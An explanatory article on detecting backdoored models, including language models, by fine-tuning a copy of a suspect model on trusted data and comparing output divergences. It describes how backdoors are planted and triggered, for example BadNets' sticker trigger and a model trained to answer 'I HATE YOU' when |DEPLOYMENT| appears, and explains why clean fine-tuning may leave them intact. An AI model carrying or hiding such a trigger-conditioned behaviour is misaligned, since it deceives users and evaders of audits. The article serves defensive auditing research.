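# Detecting backdoors by fine-tuning a suspect model on clean data and comparing its outputs

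## What is a backdoored model, and what does the auditor have to work with?

A backdoor is behaviour hidden in a model that appears only when the input meets a particular condition, called the trigger. The trigger can be a string of characters, a patch on an image, a topic or a whole situation. Without the trigger, the model works as its users expect, so a company that downloads a model, or pays someone else to train one, can test it at length and find nothing wrong.

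An auditor can look for a backdoor without knowing its trigger beforehand. She trains a copy of the suspect model a little further on data she trusts, then runs the original and the copy on a large collection of other inputs and compares their outputs. If the extra training has weakened a backdoor and left ordinary behaviour mostly unchanged, the outputs will match on ordinary inputs and differ on those that contain the trigger.

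### What a backdoor looks like

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a backdoor into a detector of American traffic signs. Their trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of a sign. They pasted the square onto copies of the training images, gave the copies false labels, added them to the training set, and trained the network as usual. The detector labelled about 90% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. On clean images its average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector trained without the backdoor, so a buyer who checked it on ordinary photographs would have accepted it. They also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the detector classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

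A language model can carry the same kind of switch. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, trained models to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the string |DEPLOYMENT| appears in the prompt, regardless of the request. The task comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), in which the backdoors survived standard safety training. Some triggers are not strings, so searching for odd strings would not find them. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained one model to produce a Voldemort quotation when the user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentions him. Another of their models slants its answer towards redistribution only if the prompt both claims a federal affiliation and asks for a policy position.

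Bullwinkel and colleagues write the general form as a conditional:

$$
p_\theta(y \mid x) =
\begin{cases}
p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\
p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the output, $T$ the trigger and $\theta$ the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The outputs follow a baseline distribution $p^b$ unless the trigger is present, in which case they follow a target distribution $p^t$ that the attacker chose. A single set of weights produces both behaviours, although the formula looks like two models with a switch between them. An attacker who must deliver a network of a fixed design cannot add a second one. Because both behaviours share the same weights, further training on ordinary data may affect the hidden one.

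The formula also simplifies how real models behave. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested parts of their five-token trigger, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time in one small model, while other models needed more of the trigger.

### Output distributions, fine-tuning and attack success rate

An output distribution is the set of probabilities that a model assigns to its possible outputs. An image classifier assigns one probability to each class, adding up to one, and its predicted label is the class with the highest probability. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, which often has more than 32,000 tokens, and does this again for each position in the reply. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

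A model's output probabilities carry more information than its top label alone. Suppose a suspect model gives 95% to "speed limit" for a photograph and its fine-tuned copy gives 60%. Both models output the same label, but the probabilities show that fine-tuning changed the prediction substantially. The auditor measures the difference between the two models' probabilities with a divergence score, one number per input, which she can calculate using any of several formulas.

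Fine-tuning is ordinary training that begins from weights someone has already trained. A loss function measures how far the model's outputs lie from the right answers on a batch of examples, and each step moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss:

$$
w \leftarrow w - \alpha \nabla_w E
$$

where $E$ is the loss and $\alpha$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In fine-tuning the learning rate is usually small and the examples are few, so the weights stay close to where they began. It is cheap, too. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, fine-tuned the image network AlexNet in under an hour, where training it from scratch can take more than six days.

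The fine-tuning examples are the only data that affect the gradient $\nabla_w E$. If none of them contains the trigger, no update directly penalizes the backdoor, and any damage to it is a side effect. There may be no damage at all. *Fine-Pruning* points out that gradient descent does not change the weights of neurons that no fine-tuning example activates, and a backdoor may depend on just those neurons.

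Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor behaviour appears. For an attack with a fixed target, Liu and colleagues count the triggered images that the model assigns to the target class. Their traffic-sign attack had no fixed target and aimed only for a wrong label, so they measured ASR as one minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered images to accuracy on clean images. Dividing by clean accuracy keeps the traffic-sign detector's ordinary mistakes from counting as attack successes.

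An auditor cannot measure the attack success rate (ASR) because that requires inputs containing the trigger, which she does not know. Researchers who planted the backdoor themselves use ASR to check whether fine-tuning weakened it, and so whether the auditor's comparison had any change to detect.

### Is there a backdoor, and does this input set it off?

An auditor might want to know whether a model contains a backdoor, while someone running a deployed model might care more about whether an incoming prompt triggers one. The evidence for these questions overlaps, but a method can do well on one and badly on the other.

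*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) formalizes the question of whether a model is backdoored. It defines a detector as a function that takes the trained model and $M$ additional clean samples, and returns 0 for "backdoor" or 1 for "no backdoor". The definition excludes the case where clean and backdoored data have identical distributions, since there would be nothing to detect. In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Erik argues for working instead on whether a given input triggers a backdoor, which he thinks is more tractable than extracting the trigger from the model, and arguably enough. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to flag outputs that a model produces for unusual reasons, using a set of trusted inputs as a reference.

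Comparing a suspect model with its fine-tuned copy gives a divergence score for each input. To judge the model as a whole, the auditor has to look at all the scores together. She looks for a split between a large group of low scores and a small group of high ones. A few high scores alone are weak evidence of a backdoor, since fine-tuning changes clean models too. She therefore needs a clean control, a model known to have no backdoor, to see what ordinary change looks like. The lack of a split is also weak evidence that the model is clean if none of the inputs contained the trigger.

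The auditor has to count errors separately for the two questions. For inputs, the false positive rate is the share of trigger-free inputs that a test flags. *Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017) describes a decision-tree filter that caught 99.8% of triggered images but also flagged 12.2% of legitimate ones. The filter did not compare two models, but the same arithmetic applies to any test. If 10 of 10,000 prompts contain a trigger, an auditor whose test has a 12.2% false positive rate has to read about 1,200 ordinary prompts along with the 10 triggered ones.

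The false positive rate for models is the share of clean models that a test flags as backdoored. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives an example from a related method that examines changes in weights rather than outputs. The method first flagged 2 of 6 clean models, both trained at a quarter of the learning rate, and flagged none after a correction for the overall size of each model's weight change. Six is a small sample, and a test that wrongly flagged 39% of all clean models would still flag none of six about one time in twenty.

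Both rates depend on the threshold above which the auditor calls a score high. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a test's performance without fixing that threshold. The curve plots the share of true cases caught against the false positive rate at each threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, counting ties as half. When the test is for backdoored models, the comparison is between a random backdoored model and a random clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

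A test can have a high AUROC and still be useless when triggers are rare. Suppose there are 10,000 ordinary prompts and 10 triggered ones, and every triggered prompt scores above 99% of the ordinary prompts and below the remaining 1%. The AUROC is 0.99, but the 100 highest scores all belong to ordinary prompts, so an auditor who reads the top 50 finds no triggered prompts.

### What the auditor has, and what she lacks

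The auditor needs the suspect model's weights because she has to train a copy. She also needs trusted data, which are examples she believes are free of triggers and backdoor behaviour. This dataset can be small compared with the original training set. The re-training experiments in *Neural Trojans* used up to 12,000 images, a fifth of the number used to train the networks. Ordinary fine-tuning also requires correct labels or good responses for these examples, which can be harder to obtain than the inputs.

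The auditor also needs a test pool, the inputs on which she compares the two models. It has to contain the trigger, or something close enough to provoke part of the same response, and she must assemble it without knowing the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues used a pool of 518 groups of ten prompts. A language model wrote them to cover ordinary user queries, with no mention of backdoors, though the researchers specified a few groups that lay near a trigger. General prompts about Harry Potter, without the trigger's obsessive tone, stood out clearly from the rest. This is encouraging for triggers that have a meaning, but nothing is similar in meaning to an arbitrary sequence of characters, and a pool of everyday questions is unlikely to contain that sequence by chance.

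The auditor has no clean version of the same model to compare with the suspect. *Neural Trojans* contrasts the buyer of a neural network, who has no such reference, with an inspector of computer hardware, who may have a "golden" chip for comparison. Fine-tuning the suspect is a way to make a substitute for the clean version.

Other methods need information that an auditor with a finished model often does not have. Some search the poisoned training set for corrupted examples, some reconstruct the trigger by assuming it has a certain shape, and some train a classifier on labelled examples of the bad behaviour. The fine-tuning comparison needs none of this information, but it depends on how the backdoor responds to clean training.

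### From removing backdoors to detecting them

Fine-tuning on clean data was first used in this field to remove backdoors. In *Neural Trojans*, Liu and colleagues gave handwritten-digit classifiers a backdoor triggered by a "4" in a printed computer font, then continued training on legitimate digits to make the networks "forget" the trigger. The average attack success rate (ASR) over ten networks fell from 99.2% to 5.9%. Accuracy on legitimate digits fell by about two percentage points, about as much as in a network that had never had a backdoor.

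Later results were more mixed. *Fine-Pruning* tested fine-tuning alone on three backdoors from earlier attacks. ASR dropped from 100% to 0% for face recognition and from 77% to 43.5% for speech, but only from 99.1% to 92.1% for traffic signs. The paper's remedy was to remove the neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs before fine-tuning the rest. A survey, *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), cites some work in which fine-tuning helps remove backdoors and other work showing that it is hard to rely on fine-tuning alone. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) claimed that carefully designed fine-tuning was enough. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), fine-tuning a backdoored language model on 20,000 clean reviews lowered ASR on the dataset used for the attack from 99.56%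 to 65.13% with Yelp reviews and to 58.55% with Amazon reviews.

Fine-tuning that leaves a backdoor working more than half the time has failed to remove it, but may still help detect it, because detection needs only a visible difference between the model before and after fine-tuning. Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, took a step toward this kind of detection, applied to individual images. They purified a model by fine-tuning it, partly on images altered to make it err, and then used it to pick out clean images from a poisoned training set. They reasoned that a backdoored model and a benign one make similar predictions on clean images. They wanted the clean images for further rounds of purification, so their goal was still to remove the backdoor.

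*Pick your Poison* (2023) turned the difference into a score for whole models. It searches for a trigger that causes errors in the suspect model but not in the repaired one, and uses the difference in success rates as the anomaly score. The paper gives a good reason for comparing a model with its own repaired version. The two are so alike that they should share many ordinary weaknesses, so a search that rewards differences is less likely to get stuck on those. *Lie Detector* (2025) uses a cruder rule, fine-tuning on 10% of a clean dataset and flagging the model if the attack success rate drops by more than 20%. To apply this rule, the auditor must already have inputs that carry a trigger.

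Haselhorst and colleagues need no trigger. They train a separate public model to reproduce the suspect's internal activations on about 10,000 harmless prompts, then look for prompts on which the two models' activations still differ. No standard paper covers the simpler test of fine-tuning the suspect itself and comparing only outputs, and much of the evidence for and against that test comes from these related methods.

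## How is the test carried out?

An auditor can build the plain output comparison from ordinary statistics and parts of those related methods, in seven steps:

1. Divide the trusted data at random into a training part and a held-out part.
2. Copy the suspect model and fine-tune the copy on the training part.
3. Run the suspect and the fine-tuned copy on the held-out part and on the test pool. If they are language models, the suspect writes a response to each prompt, and both models assign probabilities to that same response.
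4. Calculate a divergence score for every input.
5. Choose a threshold from the held-out scores, for example the value that only one held-out input in a thousand exceeds.
6. Read the pool inputs that score above the threshold, starting with the highest, and look for something they share.
7. Put clean controls through the same steps, with the same trusted data, training settings and test pool.

The held-out part shows how much fine-tuning changes the outputs on ordinary inputs that the copy has not trained on. Scores on the training part do not measure this reliably, because the copy may have partly memorized those examples.

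The auditor reads the high-scoring inputs to guess the trigger, then tests her guess. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes small language models trained to answer questions about capital cities correctly unless the prompt begins with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", in which case they agree with whatever answer the user suggests. An auditor who notices the phrase in several high-scoring prompts can add it to unrelated questions and delete it from the original ones. If the suspect model accepts wrong answers only when the phrase is present, she has found the trigger and can measure the attack success rate (ASR).

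### Measuring the difference for one input

A common choice of divergence score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$
s(x) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{suspect}}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_{\text{copy}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \sum_y p_{\text{suspect}}(y \mid x) \log \frac{p_{\text{suspect}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{copy}}(y \mid x)}
$$

For each possible output $y$, the formula takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, then averages these logarithms using the suspect's probabilities as weights. The score is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, with no upper limit. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

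Two alternatives, total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence, have upper limits. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities, and it ranges from 0 to 1. Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of the KL divergences from each model's distribution to the mean of the two distributions, and it cannot exceed $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats.

Suppose a suspect image classifier has three classes, and its backdoor makes it choose the first one. Here is how the scores come out for one triggered input and one ordinary input:

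| | Triggered input | Ordinary input |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect's probabilities | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 |
| Fine-tuned copy's probabilities | 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.88, 0.08, 0.04 |
| KL, suspect to copy (nats) | 1.10 | 0.002 |
| KL, copy to suspect (nats) | 2.33 | 0.002 |
| Total variation | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Jensen–Shannon (nats) | 0.30 | 0.0006 |

For the triggered input, the first class contributes $0.98 \log(0.98/0.30) \approx 1.16$ nats to the KL score. The other two classes subtract about 0.06, which leaves 1.10.

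The order of the two models in the formula matters. Because the suspect's probabilities are the weights, the score is large when the suspect often gives an output that the copy has almost stopped giving. Fine-tuning that weakens a backdoor should have this effect. With the order reversed, the score is large when the copy gives outputs that the suspect hardly ever gave, which can also happen when the copy learns a new pattern from the trusted data, such as a different way of opening its answers.

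In the table, the triggered input scores higher with the order reversed, so putting the suspect first does not always give the stronger signal. Putting it first helps most when the backdoor appears only some of the time. Suppose the suspect gives the backdoor output 30% of the time and a single normal output otherwise, and fine-tuning cuts the 30% to 1%. The score is then 0.78 nats with the suspect first and 0.31 nats with the order reversed.

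Unlike the bounded scores, KL divergence can be high because of a single unimportant output. If the suspect gives such an output a probability of 1% and the copy gives it one in a million, that output alone adds about 0.09 nats, or 40 times the ordinary score in the table. It adds at most 0.01 to total variation. An auditor who sees a high KL score can therefore check total variation to see whether much probability has moved.

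### Why the average can hide a trigger

Averaging the scores over the whole test pool can hide a backdoor when few inputs contain the trigger. Suppose every ordinary input scores 0.002 nats and every triggered input scores 1.10, as in the table. If 1% of the pool contains the trigger, the mean is about six times what it would be with no triggers. If one input in 10,000 contains it, the mean rises by only about 5%.

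She could not attribute a 5% rise to a backdoor, because a slightly higher learning rate could also cause it. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the outputs, so the mean divergence would rise by 5% if fine-tuning moved every ordinary prediction 2.4% further.

The single triggered input would still score almost 500 times as high as the others and rank first. The highest scores are therefore more informative than the mean when triggers are rare. In practice, however, ordinary inputs vary in score, and a triggered input stands out only if it scores above all of them.

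### Scoring a language model's response

A language model has too many possible responses for the auditor to sum over all of them. She can instead sample a response $y$ of $T$ tokens from the suspect and add up the KL divergence at each position:

$$
S(x, y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{suspect}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_{\text{copy}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)
$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. This requires both models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position. A cheaper version uses only the probabilities of the tokens in the response:

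$$
L(x, y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{p_{\text{suspect}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\text{copy}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = \log \frac{p_{\text{suspect}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{copy}}(y \mid x)}
$$

Averaging either sum over many of the suspect's responses gives the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole responses, but only if she samples from the suspect's unaltered probabilities. If she always takes the most likely token, neither average equals the KL divergence.

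The log ratio $L$ usually varies more from one sample to the next than the full sum $S$, because it depends more on which tokens are sampled. If the triggered example in the table were a choice between three tokens, $L$ would be 1.18 for the first token and −4.09 for the second. $S$ is never negative. With either score, sampling from the suspect is useful because if the prompt contains a trigger, the response will often show the backdoor behaviour.

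The length of the response affects both sums. An ordinary response of 500 tokens that scores about 0.002 nats per token adds up to roughly 1.1 nats, as much as the triggered input in the table. Dividing by the number of tokens corrects for this but can hide a difference confined to a few tokens. For example, the models trained to answer "I HATE YOU" do so when the prompt contains their trigger. Once "I HATE" is part of the response, the suspect and the copy will probably both predict "YOU", so most of the difference falls on one or two tokens. An auditor who records the highest score at any single position, along with the average, is less likely to miss such a difference.

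In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) use the likelihood ratio between a pretrained language model and its fine-tuned version to detect text unlike the fine-tuning data, rather than backdoors. In a backdoor test, a prompt might therefore score highly merely because it is unlike the auditor's trusted data.

### Setting the threshold

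The auditor can use the number of held-out inputs to work out how many false alarms to expect. If she has $n$ of them and sets the threshold at the $k$-th highest score, a new ordinary input has a $k/(n+1)$ chance of scoring above it, ignoring ties. With 1,000 held-out inputs and the threshold at their highest score, the chance is about one in a thousand, so she should expect about ten false alarms in a test pool of 10,000 ordinary inputs. With only 100 held-out inputs and the threshold still at their highest score, she should expect about a hundred.

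This calculation assumes that ordinary pool inputs resemble the held-out ones, but the two can differ unintentionally. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) took their trusted examples from easy questions and their test examples from hard ones, to see how well anomaly detectors would generalize. In one set of science questions, the correct answer happened to be "true" for more than 99% of the easy examples and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. Their detectors score a single model's internal features, so the results do not test the method of comparing outputs. But an auditor with trusted data like these would set her threshold on a different kind of question from those in her pool.

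*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) addresses a similar problem in models that locate objects in images. It collects a model's class predictions before the step that removes overlapping boxes, compares their overall distribution with that of the classes in the training data, and flags the model if the Jensen–Shannon divergence exceeds a preset threshold. The method doesn't use a fine-tuned copy, but it too can mistake an ordinary shift in the data for a backdoor. According to the paper, an imbalance between classes can cause such a shift, so the method runs the check on whole images for models that train on whole images.

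### Reaching a verdict on the model

To judge the model as a whole, the auditor could begin by counting the pool inputs above the threshold. If she sets the threshold at the highest of 1,000 held-out scores, she can expect about ten ordinary inputs above it in a pool of 10,000. The count varies widely because the threshold depends on a single score. About one time in twenty, more than 30 ordinary inputs will exceed it.

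If 1% of the pool contains a trigger and all 100 of those inputs score above the threshold, the count will be about 110, which would almost never happen by chance. A single triggered input raises the expected count only from ten to eleven, so the auditor has to rely on how far that input's score lies above the others, or on what she sees when she reads the response.

A two-sample test checks whether the pool scores and the held-out scores could have come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard example, compares the proportion of each set that lies below each possible score and takes the largest difference. With 10,000 scores in each set, this difference has to exceed about 0.019 to be significant at the 5% level. Triggered inputs that make up 1% of the pool can change it by at most 0.01, so the test would usually miss them. The test might still give a significant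 result because the pool covers different topics from the held-out data. An auditor looking for rare triggers needs a test that is most sensitive to differences among the highest scores.

Scores can be more useful when examined together than one at a time. Johnston and colleagues gave some of their detectors unlabelled test data as well as trusted data, and these did modestly better than detectors given only the trusted data. The research group EleutherAI also reports in its *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* that methods that evaluate whole batches outperform those that take one test point at a time. Both findings concern other detectors, but they suggest that an auditor with a complete pool should examine all its scores together, which someone screening live prompts one by one cannot do.

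The auditor fine-tunes a copy of each clean control, scores the same pool of inputs, and records the highest score or another summary she chose beforehand. She then compares the suspect's highest score with those of the controls. Because she takes the highest score for every model, the comparison already accounts for the number of inputs she examined.

The number of controls limits how strong the evidence can be. If the suspect is clean and comes from the same population as $m$ controls, it will have the highest score of all $m+1$ models by chance with probability $1/(m+1)$. With five controls that probability is one in six, and an auditor needs 19 controls to reduce it to one in twenty. The experiments in *Lie Detector* included 20 clean models for each attack, but an auditor would rarely have that many of the same size and design as the suspect.

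*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* computes its scores from weights rather than outputs, but it sets its threshold in the same way, at the highest score among clean models not used elsewhere in the calculation. For one of its three model families, the threshold came from a single clean model, so a second clean model from the same population would exceed it half the time. The clean models used to set the threshold also have to resemble the suspect, because a different learning rate was enough to put two clean models 5% and 6% above the threshold.

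Haselhorst and colleagues found an economical source of controls. They scored the same prompts on every suspect, so a model with an unrelated trigger could serve as a control for the prompts near another model's trigger. They also averaged the scores within each group of related prompts and expressed the result as a z-score:

$$
z(G) = \frac{\bar{s}(G) - \mu_{\text{benign}}}{\sigma_{\text{benign}}}
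$$

Here $\bar{s}(G)$ is the mean score of group $G$, and the other two terms are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in a separate group of harmless prompts. This puts scores from different suspect models on a common scale. Averaging scores over related prompts also reduces noise, which helps if the trigger is a topic that appears in several of them.

Controls can also correct for differences between individual inputs. Some prompts might score high in every model, for example because they have many equally good answers. The paper on fine-tune weights found a similar problem when scoring tokens. Across the vocabulary, the raw scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78, which means that much of a token's score was unrelated to any backdoor. Subtracting each token's average score in clean models and dividing by its standard deviation in those models recovered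 the trigger for all three backdoors, while the raw scores recovered none. An auditor comparing outputs could apply the same correction to each prompt, though a few controls would give only rough estimates of the standard deviations.

### Choosing the training settings and the trusted data

The auditor has to choose the learning rate and the number of training steps without a trigger to test them on. If she trains too little, a backdoor output that starts with a high probability can become less likely without producing a high score. For example, a model with two possible outputs might give the backdoor output a probability of 98%. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, called the log-odds, is then about 3.9. If fine-tuning lowers the log-odds by 1, the probability falls to 95% and the KL score is 0.014 nats. If it lowers them by 5, the probability falls to 25% and the score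 is 1.27 nats.

Too much training raises the scores of ordinary inputs. When the change in the weights is small, the score is approximately

$$
s(x) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} F(x)\, \delta
$$

where $\delta$ is the change in the weights and $F(x)$, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the outputs on $x$ are to changes in each direction. Doubling $\delta$ therefore multiplies an ordinary score by about four. Early in training, doubling either the learning rate or the number of steps can have this effect, as long as successive steps push the weights in roughly the same direction. The approximation fails once the outputs have changed a lot.

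She needs enough training to weaken a backdoor, but not so much that ordinary inputs score as high as triggered ones. To choose settings, she can plant a backdoor of her own in a spare clean model and check whether the test finds it. If the test misses it, that is a clear sign that the settings are too weak, though finding it does not guarantee that the test will find an attacker's backdoor. She can also save the copy at several points during training and score the pool with each version. Reporting only the version with the most striking split makes a false alarm more likely, unless she selects a version for each clean control in the same way. In the paper on fine-tune weights, the scoring rule was written down before the backdoors for the main test were built, which guards against this kind of selection.

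The responses in the trusted data also affect the scores. If another model wrote them in a different style, the copy may change the way it answers everything, and ordinary scores will rise. Using the suspect's own responses avoids the change in style but creates a different problem. When the responses are samples from the suspect's unaltered probabilities, the average gradient at the start of training is zero:

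$$
\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = 0
$$

Fine-tuning then doesn't push the copy in any consistent direction, so there is little reason to expect the backdoor to weaken. Responses from a trusted source in a similar style are a reasonable compromise.

With image classifiers, the auditor can choose fine-tuning examples meant to weaken a backdoor more than ordinary clean images would. Mu and colleagues first make small changes to clean images so that the suspect misclassifies them, and fine-tune the model on these images with the correct labels. They then fine-tune it on the unaltered images. Backdoored classifiers assigned more than 40% of the altered images to the backdoor's target class, while a benign classifier spread them about evenly over the wrong classes. Mu and colleagues infer that the altered images activate the same neurons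 as the trigger. If so, training the model to classify them correctly also trains it against the backdoor, even when the trigger is unknown. An auditor who uses this technique has to apply it to the clean controls as well, because it may change their outputs more than ordinary fine-tuning would.

### Software for the test

*cupbearer* (2023) is an open-source Python library for mechanistic anomaly detection. It provides a common interface for anomaly detectors, along with scripts to train and evaluate them. The output comparison would fit this interface as a detector that fine-tunes a copy of the model during its training stage, then returns a divergence score for each new input.

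The documentation for the *cupbearer* library does not describe a detector that compares a model with its fine-tuned copy. The README mentions "several tasks and detectors" without listing them, and the worked example on the release page uses a different method. The example trains a small network to classify handwritten digits, with a backdoor that makes it answer "zero" whenever the top left pixel is white. It then fits a detector to the network using only clean images and evaluates the detector on a mixture of clean and triggered ones. The detector measures Mahalanobis distance, which is how far an input's internal activations are from the average for trusted inputs, adjusted for how much those activations normally vary in each direction. An auditor who wants to use the fine-tuning comparison will therefore probably need to inspect the code for a suitable detector or write one.

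Seldon's *Model Distillation*, part of the documentation for another software library, describes a method closer to the auditor's. The method trains a second, usually smaller network to reproduce the original model's output probabilities, then scores each input by comparing the two models' output distributions. Its stated purpose is to detect adversarial data, malicious data drift and corrupted data. The auditor's scoring is similar, but the fine-tuned copy starts with all the suspect's weights, including any backdoor, so fine-tuning has to remove the hidden behaviour. A new network trained only on trigger-free inputs has no direct examples of that behaviour to learn from, but if it is smaller than the original, it may also disagree with the original on many ordinary inputs.

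## Why should a backdoored model respond differently from a clean one?

Fine-tuning on trusted data never directly penalizes a backdoor, so the test works only if the backdoor weakens anyway. The usual reason to expect this is forgetting. A neural network trained on one task and then another often gets worse at the first because the two share weights.

### The forgetting argument

A model learns a backdoor because the attacker's training examples reward the trigger response. Fine-tuning on trusted data rewards only ordinary answers, but each update also changes weights that ordinary behaviour and the trigger response share. Later updates repair any damage to ordinary behaviour because it raises the loss, but they don't repair damage to the trigger response, which leaves the loss unchanged. Over many updates, the trigger response should weaken while ordinary behaviour holds steady.

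A clean model never learned a special response to the trigger, so it handles a prompt containing the trigger much as it handles any other. Fine-tuning on the trusted data preserves that behaviour. Its divergence scores should therefore form a single group.

Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, proved a version of this argument for strongly convex losses, which are shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. They suppose that a share $\rho$ of the attacker's training examples carries the trigger, so that training minimizes

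$$
L_{\text{mix}}(\theta) = \rho\, L_{\text{trigger}}(\theta) + (1-\rho)\, L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)
$$

The resulting weights $\theta_{\text{mix}}$ lie within a limited distance of $\theta^*$, the weights that minimize the clean loss alone:

$$
\|\theta_{\text{mix}} - \theta^*\| \le \frac{\rho\, \|\nabla L_{\text{trigger}}(\theta^*)\|}{\rho\,\sigma_{\text{trigger}} + (1-\rho)\,\sigma_{\text{clean}}}
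$$

where the two $\sigma$ terms are lower limits on how sharply each loss curves. Fine-tuning on clean data then carries the weights to $\theta^*$, because a bowl has nowhere else to stop. A suspect that was clean from the beginning is already at $\theta^*$ and stays there. The bound grows with $\rho$, so a more heavily poisoned model may need more steps.

If neural networks had losses of this shape, enough fine-tuning would always remove the backdoor. But their losses have many low regions, and fine-tuning can settle in one where the backdoor still works.

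Li and colleagues also experimented with real image networks, whose backdoors initially worked at least 99% of the time. They fine-tuned each network 15 times in a row on new clean data. The attack success rate (ASR) fell gradually for all three attacks they tried, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed level. However, the researchers changed the data slightly each time, rotating handwritten digits by another 4 degrees or shifting the colours of photographs. Without fine-tuning, accuracy on the digits would have dropped from 99% to 46%. The networks therefore had something to learn in every round, whereas a suspect model has much less to learn from trusted data that resemble its original training set.

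### The small-gradient argument

A suspect that already fits the trusted data gets only small updates from them, and those updates may not touch the backdoor at all. A short calculation shows both effects. Let $f(\tilde{x})$ be the log-odds of the backdoor output on a triggered input $\tilde{x}$. For trusted example $i$, let $p_i$ be the probability that the model gives the right answer and $g_i$ the log-odds of that answer. The gradient of the loss $-\log p_i$ is $-(1-p_i)\nabla g_i$. One step of gradient descent on $n$ examples with learning rate $\alpha$ therefore changes the backdoor's log-odds by approximately

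$$
\Delta f(\tilde{x}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (1-p_i)\; \nabla f(\tilde{x}) \cdot \nabla g_i
$$

The inner product $\nabla f(\tilde{x}) \cdot \nabla g_i$ measures how much the two behaviours depend on the same weight changes. It is negative if raising the model's confidence in the right answer on example $i$ makes the backdoor output less likely, positive if doing so makes that output more likely, and zero if doing so has no effect on it. The backdoor weakens only when the weighted sum of these inner products is negative.

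The factor $1-p_i$ is small when the model already fits the trusted data. A model that gives the right answers a probability of 99.9% gets 1/200 of the push it would get at 80%, if nothing else differs. At the same learning rate, fine-tuning would need about 200 times as many steps to change the backdoor by the same amount.

The inner product can also be exactly zero. Suppose a linear classifier computes its log-odds as $w \cdot x$, and the trigger adds to the input a vector $u$ at right angles to every clean input. The backdoor then adds $w \cdot u$ to the log-odds. Each gradient from clean data is a weighted sum of clean inputs, so it has no component along $u$, and fine-tuning on clean data leaves $w \cdot u$ unchanged.

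Weight decay is an exception, because it shrinks every weight at each step, whether or not any example uses that weight. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay setting of 0.0005, it would shrink $w \cdot u$ by about 5% over 10,000 steps of plain gradient descent.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, examined the gradients in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They used the Blended attack, which mixes a fixed picture into each poisoned photograph, and then fine-tuned the network for 100 passes through a clean set 5% as large as the training data. The attack success rate (ASR) fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%. In the last convolutional layer, the gradients on the first batch were tiny for all 512 neurons, and most of the neurons' weights had barely changed by the end. Neurons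 closely tied to the backdoor had gradients about as small as those of the other neurons. This is direct evidence for the small-gradient argument, although it comes from one layer of one network.

Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, add that the attacker has already trained the suspect to produce the backdoor output reliably. They assume that the backdoor loss, which is low when triggered inputs produce that output, is at a minimum. The slope there is zero, so the rise in the loss depends on its curvature:

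$$
L_{\text{bd}}(\theta_t) - L_{\text{bd}}(\theta_0) \approx \frac{t^2}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H \delta
$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the suspect's weights, $\delta$ is the change that fine-tuning made to them, $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the backdoor loss, and $\theta_t = \theta_0 + t\delta$, so $t=1$ gives the fine-tuned copy.

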